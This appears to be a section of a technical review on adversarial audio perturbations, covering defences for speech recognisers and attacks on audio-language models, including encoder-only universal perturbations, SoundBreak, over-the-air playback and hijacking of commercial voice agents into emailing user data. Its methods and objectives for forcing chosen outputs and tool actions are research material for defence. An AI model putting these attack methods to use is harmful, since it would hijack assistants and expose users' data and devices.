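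Adversarial training can make sound classifiers much less accurate. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) trained six network designs on four kinds of spectrogram from two collections of everyday sounds. They created the adversarial training examples with the one-step attack, which takes little compute. Accuracy dropped in all 48 cases, by 6.89 to 29.12%. The most accurate classifier of city sounds fell from 91.4% to about 65%, if the paper's figures are percentage points.

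In return, the attacks became less effective. With a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm, the average fooling rate was between 49 and 59%. Without that limit, the rate rose above 90% for every classifier. However, the perturbations had to be 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before training, or about 3 to 9 dB louder. Sallo and colleagues measured these perturbations on spectrograms, so it's unclear how large the difference would be in a waveform.

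The speaker-identification study with the autoencoder shows how the cost depends on the budget used in training. Here the attacks in training and testing were both iterated:

| Largest change per sample in training | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, limit 0.001 | Under attack, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 19.8% |
| 0.01 | 70.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% |

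Defending against the smaller perturbations had little downside, but it gave little protection against perturbations ten times as large. Training on a weak attack can also leave a system unreliable on unaltered recordings. After training with one-step perturbations of up to 0.1, the system correctly identified the speaker in 96.1% of recordings under that same attack but in only 46.4% of unaltered recordings, apparently because it had come to depend on the perturbation.

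A transformation can sometimes make adversarial training work better. The study of 22 transformations also trained a neural network to identify 251 speakers. Adversarial training alone lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.1% to 95.7% and raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 0% to 53.8%. Adding feature compression, which groups similar frames and replaces each group with its average, raised these accuracies to 97.8% and 85.5%. The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the network receives a slightly different version of each recording every time.

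This is one of the strongest results for speaker recognition, because the attacker had the weights and averaged over 50 random draws. Stronger attack settings reduced its advantage over ordinary adversarial training from 32 to 13.62 percentage points. Other combinations were disappointing, and adding median smoothing made the adversarially trained network easier to attack. Adversarial training gave no protection against a signal-processing attack, and accuracy stayed at 0.03%.

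### Randomised smoothing and certificates

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the labels of only a limited share of them. If the most common label has a large enough lead, this limit makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change the result.

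Suppose the noise in each sample follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and one label wins with probability p, which is more than one half. No perturbation can then change the winning label if

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,z(p)$$

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. A proven limit of this kind is called a certificate. For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, z(p) is 2.33 and the limit is 0.233. If the perturbation is spread evenly over a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, this allows about 60 steps of 16-bit audio per sample. Over ten seconds, it allows only about 19.

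The certificate holds however much the attacker knows, so no adaptive attack can break it. But it covers only perturbations up to the stated size under the stated measure, and excludes larger ones even if they are inaudible. An attack that rebuilds the sound from altered features, as in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, may change the waveform far more than this limit allows while people still understand the words. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the winning label is correct. The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

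In the speaker-identification study, smoothing was much more effective than adversarial training. With σ = 0.2 and a network retrained on noisy speech, accuracy was 98.0% without an attack and 97.7% under an iterated attack with a limit of 0.01. The same network without smoothing scored 0.5% under that attack. At a limit of 0.1, smoothing raised accuracy only to 18.9%. The study used one noisy copy per recording, because more copies brought no improvement, so its results are experimental and carry no certificate of robustness.

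The study got its best overall results by combining smoothing with a vocoder, a network that regenerates the waveform from its spectrogram. This raised average accuracy under attack from 52% to 93%. The averages appear to include one-step attacks, which the undefended system already withstood 75 to 98% of the time, so the gain against strong attacks was probably larger than the average gain.

Speech recognition is harder to defend with added noise than speaker identification. If a recording peaks at full scale and has a crest factor of 18 dB, noise with σ = 0.2 is about 4 dB louder than the speech. A network that only has to tell 40 voices apart can apparently still work at that noise level, but even the large Whisper model made far more errors when the noise was only as loud as the speech. The 2026 defence for spoken dialogue systems mentioned earlier tries to use noise more efficiently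 by matching it to the masking threshold.

Transcripts are also harder to put to a vote. Suppose that somebody says "turn on the kitchen light" and five noisy copies give these transcripts:

- turn on a kitchen light
- turn on the kitchen lights
- turn in the kitchen light
- turn on the chicken light
- turn the kitchen light

Each transcript gets one vote, and none of them is correct. Voting word by word would recover the right sentence, but the software first has to align the transcripts. In the last transcript, "the" is the second word, and the software has to match it with the third word of the others. With longer sentences and more errors, there may be several plausible alignments, and the winning words may form a sentence that makes no sense.

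Certifying a whole transcript requires the recogniser to produce the same exact sentence reliably under noise. If each word stays correct with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, a 20-word sentence is entirely correct only 36% of the time, and the formula above gives no guarantee. A defender could instead certify the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the transcript contains a command to open a door, but this would not protect the rest of the text.

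### Removing what people cannot hear

*Dompteur* accepts that attacks will sometimes succeed and tries to make them audible. It uses the masking threshold in the opposite way from an attacker who hides a perturbation beneath it. If S is the level of the recording at time n and frequency k, and H the threshold, the filter keeps or removes each part of the spectrum according to

$$M(n,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(n,k)\le H(n,k)+\Phi\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

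The filter removes more sound as the margin Φ increases. Where the threshold is 35 dB, a sound at 42 dB gets through if Φ is 0 but not if Φ is 12. A second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

An ordinary Kaldi recogniser uses some of what the filter removes, so the team retrained one on filtered speech. Filtering the input raised the ordinary recogniser's word error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%, while the retrained version had a rate of 6.10%.

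The adaptive attacker knew everything about the system and could add as much noise as necessary. The task was to make each of 50 recordings produce "send secret financial report". The attacker tried four step sizes and kept the quietest success for each recording:

| System | WER on ordinary speech | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
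| *Dompteur*, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| *Dompteur*, Φ = 6 | – | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| *Dompteur*, Φ = 9 | – | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| *Dompteur*, Φ = 12 | – | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| *Dompteur*, Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

Removing only the sounds that people supposedly cannot hear (Φ = 0) stopped no attacks and made the perturbations only slightly louder. The large effects came from also removing sounds somewhat above the threshold, which reduced accuracy. The paper highlights that perturbations became 24.33 dB louder on average than those of an attack with masking, but this figure comes from Φ = 12, where only two attacks succeeded.

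The attacks may also have failed partly because they were hard to optimise. The gradient is zero wherever the filter removes the sound, so the attacker cannot tell from it that a louder sound there would get through. Larger steps can cross the threshold by chance. At Φ = 9, attacks with the smallest step size succeeded on four recordings and those with the largest on 23, which suggests that a better search could find more successful attacks. The paper acknowledges that attacks on other recordings might work even at Φ = 14.

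In a listening test with 355 people, ratings differed significantly between versions. But the versions included a clean copy and a deliberately noisy one, so the main statistical test would almost certainly have found a difference anyway. The noise levels are more convincing evidence. At a segmental SNR of −15.6 dB, the perturbation typically has about 36 times the power of the speech, so anyone with normal hearing would notice it.

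An audible attack can still succeed, depending on who is listening. Someone who hears a burst of noise from a loudspeaker just before the front door unlocks may well intervene. If the device is in an empty room, or the recording goes straight from one computer to another, nobody hears the noise. A speaker who wants to avoid identification by a surveillance system may not mind a noisy recording.

People can hear a perturbation without realising what it is, as many listeners did in the *CommanderSong* test. *Dompteur* argues that an audible attack loses much of its malicious impact, but sets future work the stricter goal of ensuring that an attack succeeds only if a person can also hear the target words. The attacker would then have little advantage over someone who says the command aloud. The recogniser would still act on that person's command, so the device would need another way to check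 who is allowed to open the door.

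## What carries over to audio-language models

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input. A user can talk to it, or play it a recording of a meeting and ask for a summary. Some of these models can use tools, such as a program that sends email, so an attacker who controls the output may be able to trigger an action. Most research on perturbations against these models dates from 2025 and 2026 and reuses many methods developed for speech recognisers.

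### How sound reaches the language model

In the usual design, an audio encoder converts the recording into a sequence of vectors. A connecting layer, often a small network, translates these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model receives them with any written instruction and produces an answer token by token. Developers often take the encoder from a speech recogniser. Qwen2-Audio, an open-weight model from Alibaba and a frequent target in this research, has an encoder based on the one in Whisper-large-v3.

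In a cascaded system, a recogniser transcribes the speech and the language model receives only the text. An attacker who can force a chosen transcription controls everything the language model receives from the recording, so the older attacks apply unchanged. But the attacker can send the language model only words, and the operator can log and read the transcript. An audio-language model produces no intermediate transcript, and its encoder also passes on music, background sounds and tone of voice.

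Some audio-language models turn sound into discrete tokens. They compare each encoder vector with a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook, and pass on only the number of the nearest entry. Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked 13 open models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026). Nine of these models use continuous vectors, three use discrete tokens and one combines the two.

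### The inheritance argument

There is a simple argument that audio-language models inherit the weaknesses of recognisers:

1. An attacker who has a model's weights can compute how each audio sample affects its output.
2. Developers reuse published encoders, so an attacker often has the part that processes the sound even if the language model is secret.
3. A change in the encoder's output changes the model's answer.
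4. An attacker who can control a published encoder's output can therefore control the answers of models built on it.

The claim about gradients has the best support. In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) computed sounds of two and four seconds by following the gradient through the whole of Qwen2-Audio. The targets were "Hey Qwen" and two longer commands, to delete calendar events and to send money. The model output the exact target in all ten generated answers at every setting, even when no sample exceeded 0.01 of full scale (328 steps of 16-bit audio). These sounds had no speech beneath them, so they resemble the synthetic commands used against Sphinx more than a standard adversarial example. This also made the attack easier, because the sound did not have to override anything a person was saying.

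An obvious objection is that discrete tokens remove the gradient an attacker needs. Suppose a codebook has two entries, at 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs 0.40. The model passes on entry 0, and does so until the value passes 0.5. A perturbation that moves the value to 0.45 therefore leaves the token unchanged. The gradient is zero, so the attacker cannot tell that the change helped.

Chen and colleagues got around this by using a smooth substitute to compute the gradient, while the model still made the hard choice. In the example, a substitute might give entry 1 a weight of 12% at 0.40 and 27% at 0.45, so the attacker knows to continue in that direction. Carlini and Wagner had earlier dealt with MP3 compression similarly.

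The substitute worked well on two of the three models with discrete tokens, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, so discrete tokens don't prevent attacks in general. SpeechGPT produced the target text in only 23 to 57% of attempts, depending on the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its smaller vocabulary, which gives the attacker fewer ways to adjust the input. SpeechGPT has only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in the other two. Their explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish it.

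Many audio-language models reuse an existing speech encoder, but attacks on the original encoder may not carry over to them. Two models may share an encoder's architecture but not its weights, and further training changes the weights of a borrowed encoder. That training may still leave many weak points in place, as Abdullah and colleagues suspected of iFlytek's recogniser. None of the studies discussed here reports a direct test, which would compute a perturbation on the published Whisper encoder and play it to several language models built on that encoder.

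As for the third premise, the answer depends on the encoder's output, but also on the user's instruction, what the language model learned in training and, in some models, a video. Chen and colleagues found that in failed attacks, the model's attention tended to shift from the altered audio to the instruction. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes output the attacker's false statement and corrected it later in the same response.

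The third premise also does not fully support the conclusion, because changing an answer is an untargeted attack and controlling it is a targeted one. Between them, two studies of attacks on the encoder cover both kinds.

### Controlling the answer through the encoder

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, computed universal perturbations for Qwen2-Audio without using any gradients from its language model. They generated a spoken version of the target command with text-to-speech software and recorded the encoder's output for it. Then they looked for a perturbation that makes the encoder produce nearly the same output for any other recording. If $E_i(x)$ is the encoder's vector for frame i of a recording x, and $H_i$ the corresponding vector for the spoken command, they solved

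$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb E_{x}\left[\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),\,H_i\big)\Big)\right]\quad\text{such that}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.02$$

where L is the number of frames. The loss is zero when every vector points in the same direction as its counterpart. The language model then receives almost the same input as if somebody had spoken the command, and responds accordingly.

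They used LibriSpeech recordings to compute one perturbation per command, over 30,000 steps, and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three other sets: a harder part of LibriSpeech, spoken requests in three varieties of English (MInDS-14), and one-second recordings of single words (Speech Commands). An attack succeeded if the model's transcription matched the command exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted spellings such as "Quinn".

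| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MInDS-14 | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| LibriSpeech | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Speech Commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

This is strong evidence that an attacker can choose this model's output through its encoder alone, because the recordings were new to the attack and came from many speakers. The five-word target also worked much more often than the two-word one, although longer targets give an attack more chances to fail. One reason may be that this attack imitates the whole spoken command at once instead of pushing the model towards one token after another.

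The method also needed only 7.8 GB of graphics memory, half as much as computing gradients through the whole model, and ran 3.7 times as fast. Ziv and colleagues compared only the memory use and speed of the two approaches, so an attack on the whole model might still succeed more often or work with a quieter perturbation.

Their conclusions go further than their experiment in two respects. They describe the third target as "behavioral hijacking", but they scored transcriptions, which don't show whether an assistant that wrongly transcribes a recording as "unlock the door" would then operate the lock. They also argue that the attack threatens the many products that reuse public encoders, but they tested one model, and by "transfer" they mean transfer to new recordings, not to other models.

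Random noise with the same peak unsurprisingly never produced a target phrase. The spoken command itself, mixed in at the same peak level, would have been a more informative control. Without it, it's unclear how much better the optimised perturbation works than a quiet voice. It would also help to ask listeners whether they hear words in the perturbation, since the loss favours perturbations that the encoder treats like speech.

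### SoundBreak

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take sound, video and text together, but altered only the sound. Their main target was VideoLLaMA2, which combines the BEATs audio encoder with a language model of seven billion parameters. They also used Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. The attacks were untargeted and counted as successful if they turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

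Each perturbation is ten seconds long and repeats for as long as the video lasts. The team started from a recording of bells and adjusted it with six losses. One lowers the probability of the correct answer, and another pushes the encoder's output away from its normal direction. Three change how much the model attends to the sound or the video, or make its attention more random. The last changes the vectors inside the language model. The team computed the perturbations on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about ordinary videos. The tests used 2,000 questions from AVQA, 2,000 about musical performances from Music-AVQA, and videos of everyday activities from AVSD, which the model had to describe.

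| What the loss acts on | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | Scale-invariant SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 10.3% | 10.7% | 50.4% | −11.48 dB |
| Encoder output | 89.1% | 12.9% | 57.0% | −1.77 dB |
| Attention to the video | 18.7% | 7.9% | 49.3% | −1.02 dB |
| Attention to the sound | 56.2% | 9.8% | 43.9% | 0.33 dB |
| Randomness of attention | 17.2% | 9.8% | 45.7% | 0.05 dB |
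| Vectors inside the language model | 15.1% | 10.3% | 41.5% | 0.56 dB |
| All six | 96.0% | 13.8% | 59.5% | −6.23 dB |

With all six losses, VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVQA fell from 95.6% to 3.9%, although the video was unchanged. Guessing among a handful of options would score higher, so the perturbation apparently steers the model towards wrong answers rather than just depriving it of useful sound.

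These perturbations are very loud. The scale-invariant SNR ignores overall differences in volume, and at −6.23 dB the added sound has about four times the power of the original. The team tried limits from 0.3 to 1.0 of full scale, 15 to 50 times the limit in the attack by Ziv and colleagues. The paper's summary reports a success rate of up to 96% and success at low distortion, with a positive SNR, but no single attack achieves both. Among attacks with a positive SNR, the best success rate on AVQA is 56%.

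Loudness alone does not explain the errors. The loudest perturbation, which lowers the probability of the correct answer, changed only 10% of the AVQA answers, while the much quieter one that acts on the encoder changed 89%.

Hussain and colleagues conclude from this comparison that attacks on the encoder work best, but their additional experiments weaken that conclusion. The 10% comes from 300,000 optimisation steps on 2,000 examples. With 500,000 steps on 10,000 examples, the same loss reached 93%. When they ran the encoder attack until it stopped improving, its success rate was only 49% at a limit of 0.3 and 74% at 1.0. They acknowledge that success rates depend on the random starting conditions, so a ranking based on one run per loss is not very reliable.

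The perturbations also depended on the kind of video, so they were universal within one collection but much less so outside it. One that the team computed with the encoder loss on musical performances changed 89% of correct answers about music but only 2% of those on AVQA.

Hussain and colleagues describe transfer between models as limited, but they measured it with a weak attack. That attack, which lowers the correct answer's probability, succeeded on 10.3% of VideoLLaMA2's answers, 4.6% of Qwen 2.5 Omni's and 3.6% of Qwen 3 Omni's. Perturbations computed on the two Qwen models changed only 5.1% and 4.4% of answers on the model they were made for, so their failure on other models is weak evidence that transfer is limited. The transfer table does not include the attack with a 96% success rate.

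The team also tested the perturbations on Whisper. The one that acts on VideoLLaMA2's encoder succeeded in 97% of cases and the one that acts on attention to the video in only 18%, although their SNRs differ by less than 1 dB. These results don't fit well with the team's conclusion that recognisers respond mainly to how strongly the sound is distorted. Since Whisper has a different encoder from VideoLLaMA2, the 97% looks like transfer, though only of an untargeted attack with a very loud perturbation.

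The version that Hussain and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026 covers four models and adds simulated room responses. They report that the attacks remain effective under these simulated conditions.

### Technique by technique

| Technique | Does it carry over? | Main evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform gradients | Directly with continuous vectors, in changed form with discrete tokens | Sadasivan and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | An explanation of SpeechGPT's resistance |
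| Sequence losses | Directly for cross-entropy, but the CTC loss does not fit free text | Sadasivan and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | A loss for behaviour instead of wording |
| Masking thresholds | No evidence so far | – | Any attack that uses them, with listeners |
| Averaging over rooms | In changed form | Sadasivan and colleagues; Hussain and colleagues | Repeated playings in many real rooms |
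| Universal perturbations | Directly, and also across instructions | Ziv and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Tests on several models with one encoder |
| Query search | No evidence so far | – | Query counts for models that return only text |
| Transfer | In changed form, to close relatives of a published model | Chen and colleagues | Transfer rates for unrelated models |
| Defences | Input transformations do, along with their weaknesses | Sadasivan and colleagues | Adaptive attacks |

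The cross-entropy loss carries over because an audio-language model produces tokens the same way an attention-based recogniser does. Sadasivan and colleagues minimised the target's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average cross-entropy per token, so minimising one minimises the other. The CTC loss is unsuitable for answers to questions about a recording because it is designed for output that follows the recording frame by frame.

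For playback through the air, Sadasivan and colleagues averaged over random delays, noise and SpecAugment, which deletes randomly chosen frequency bands. They did not simulate echoes. They played the result on a laptop and recorded it with a phone. The model never produced the target without these variations, with delays alone, or with delays and noise. Delays with SpecAugment raised the success rate to 70%, and all three raised it to 100%.

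Each of these rates comes from ten answers that the model generated with different random seeds. The seeds vary the model's choice of words, not the sound, so the experiment doesn't show how often the attack would work in another room, or even when played again in the same one. The older studies that played each example several times, in several rooms, are better evidence of this. In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) complain more generally that researchers have left out important features of real acoustics because over-the-air attacks are hard to test at scale.

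Universal perturbations have a new use against audio-language models, where one perturbation can work across many instructions. Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who can alter a recording that somebody else will give to the model, such as a video's soundtrack, but doesn't know what that person will ask about it. They therefore kept the recording fixed, averaged the loss over 100 instructions, and tested the result on 100 others. Across all kinds of goal, the attacks succeeded 79 to 96% of the time on average.

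*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) builds on the prepended sound from *Muting Whisper*. It describes short sounds that silence Qwen2-Audio or make it perform a different task from the one the user requested. Some versions take effect only for speakers of a particular gender or language.

These studies don't test query search, and Hussain and colleagues call effective attacks without access to the weights an open challenge. The older searches compared scores, or at least relied on getting the same answer to the same recording. An audio-language model that generates its words partly at random may answer the same recording differently each time, so an attacker would need extra queries to tell whether a change had helped.

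### What counts as success

A transcript has a correct version, so a targeted attack on a recogniser either produces the target or fails. An answer in free text can do what the attacker wants in many different wordings. Suppose the attacker wants an assistant to unlock a door, and the software counts any answer that contains the words "unlock the door":

| Answer | Contains the words? | Did the attacker succeed? |
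|---|---|---|
| "Unlock the door" | yes | unclear |
| "Done, your front door is open." | no | yes, if it's true |
| "The speaker asks me to unlock the door." | yes | no |
| "I can't unlock the door without a PIN." | yes | no |

Chen and colleagues therefore used two measures. The first was the share of responses that contain the exact target text, which averaged 89 to 95% depending on the goal. The second was the share that showed the intended behaviour, as judged by three language models, which averaged 84 to 94%. The small difference suggests that a model that outputs the target text usually shows the intended behaviour too. But this depends on the judges, which may disagree about whether the same goal was achieved.

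For attacks that misuse tools, the team multiplied three rates: how often the model tried to use a tool, how often the request had valid syntax, and how often it then ran with the right name and details. If each rate is 95%, the attack succeeds 86% of the time. This is the most convincing measure because it counts what the system did, without anyone having to interpret an answer.

Untargeted attacks are even harder to score. For AVSD, Hussain and colleagues had a language model compare each description with what is known about the video, and counted an attack as successful if the verdict changed from correct to incorrect. All seven perturbations succeeded between 42% and 59% of the time, including those that changed few AVQA answers. Some of these verdicts might have changed even without an attack, because two acceptable descriptions of the same video can differ in details and a strict judge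 may reject one of them. A control with harmless noise of similar loudness would show how often this happens.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested an untargeted attack, in which noise disrupts somebody else's speech. They counted the attack as successful when the model's perplexity for its own answer was above the 99th percentile for clean recordings. With noise of up to 0.1 of full scale, 63% of answers passed this threshold, compared with 17% for random noise. The word error rate, measured against the model's transcript of the clean recording, was 55% for the attack and 21% for random noise.

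Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, and a model can be wrong without being uncertain. In SoundBreak, VideoLLaMA2's wrong AVQA answers under the strongest attack had an average confidence of 0.85, compared with 0.93 for clean recordings. Confidence, as Hussain and colleagues define it, is the reciprocal of perplexity, so 0.85 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.18. Sadasivan and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 1.16 for clean speech. The models and tasks differ, but a fluent and confident wrong answer would tend to escape their perplexity test.

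### Audibility

Most of these papers test audibility less strictly than the work of 2018 and 2019. Schönherr's and Qin's teams ran listening tests, while Ziv's, Hussain's and Sadasivan's teams report none.

Ziv and colleagues base their claim of minimal perceptual distortion on the limit of 0.02 and a spectrogram of the altered recording that looks much like the original's. For a recording with the typical peak in Neekhara's experiments, that limit allows a perturbation at about −26 dB, which is louder than Carlini and Wagner's average. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* applies the same limit and states that it keeps the sound undetectable. This claim particularly needs a listening test, because a sound played before the speech has nothing to mask it.

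Sadasivan and colleagues call their noise stealthy, but the over-the-air version can reach a tenth of full scale. SoundBreak relies on scale-invariant SNR and on LPIPS, an image-similarity measure that the team applied to spectrograms, but neither measure establishes what a person would hear.

Chen and colleagues report more measures, including the SNR, a distance between mel-cepstral coefficients and, for speech, STOI and PESQ. They also shaped the perturbation differently, by filtering short stretches of the recording so that the result sounds like natural reverberation. A listener may well notice the echo without finding it suspicious, so "imperceptible", the word in the paper's title, may not describe the recording. SNR is a poor guide here because even an unremarkable echo can change the waveform a great deal.

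### Defences

Sadasivan and colleagues tested three transformations against their "Hey Qwen" sound, both as a file and after playback and recording:

| Transformation | Original file | Recorded through the air |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate changed by 40% or more | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25 to 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
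| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

The figures are the attack's success rates. EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, looks like the best defence here. But the attacker had not prepared for any of these transformations, and the history of input transformations for recognisers gives little reason to expect such results to last. Sadasivan and colleagues say so too. They also found that a sound computed with random delays still worked when they shifted it in time, while one computed without them failed. The tests don't measure how much the transformations harm the model's understanding of ordinary speech.

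Telling the model to ignore background noise did not help. With that instruction in place, the targeted attack still succeeded every time.

Ziv and colleagues argue that safety training of the language model is not enough if an attacker can control what the encoder passes on. They suggest adversarial training of the encoder, randomised features, and detectors for unusual encoder outputs. Hussain and colleagues suggest checking whether the sound and the video agree, which would not help a model that receives only sound. Neither team tested its proposals.

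Audio jailbreaks, which try to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, are a separate problem. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose moderation improved security only slightly across 12 models.

Some safeguards do not depend on the audio. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that their test leaves out protections such as a password check before a payment. An assistant that asks for on-screen confirmation before sending money would stop an attack that controls only the sound, regardless of what the audio encoder passes to the language model.

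### Open-weight and closed models

Nearly all the success rates in this section come from models with public weights, so the attackers could compute gradients through the same encoder, and usually the same language model, that they tested.

The evidence on commercial systems is thinner. Chen and colleagues computed audio on their own computers and used it against three voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. They report that the agents ran web searches, downloaded files and emailed a user's information without authorisation. They informed both companies. Their results show that the attack can lead to real actions in a commercial product, but both companies publish the weights of related models, Voxtral-Mini and Phi-4-Multimodal. The attackers therefore had access to models closely related to their targets, much like someone attacking a speech service built from a public pretrained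 recogniser.

The main result for models without a published relative comes from tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) attacked it with audio computed on eight open models. The attacks never succeeded in one setting, but in another they succeeded in at least 13 to 34% of attempts, depending on the open model. GPT-4o-Audio is old by 2026 standards, and the result concerns jailbreaks, not small perturbations of somebody else's recording. None of these studies shows that a perturbation computed on an open model can make an unrelated closed model produce a chosen sentence.
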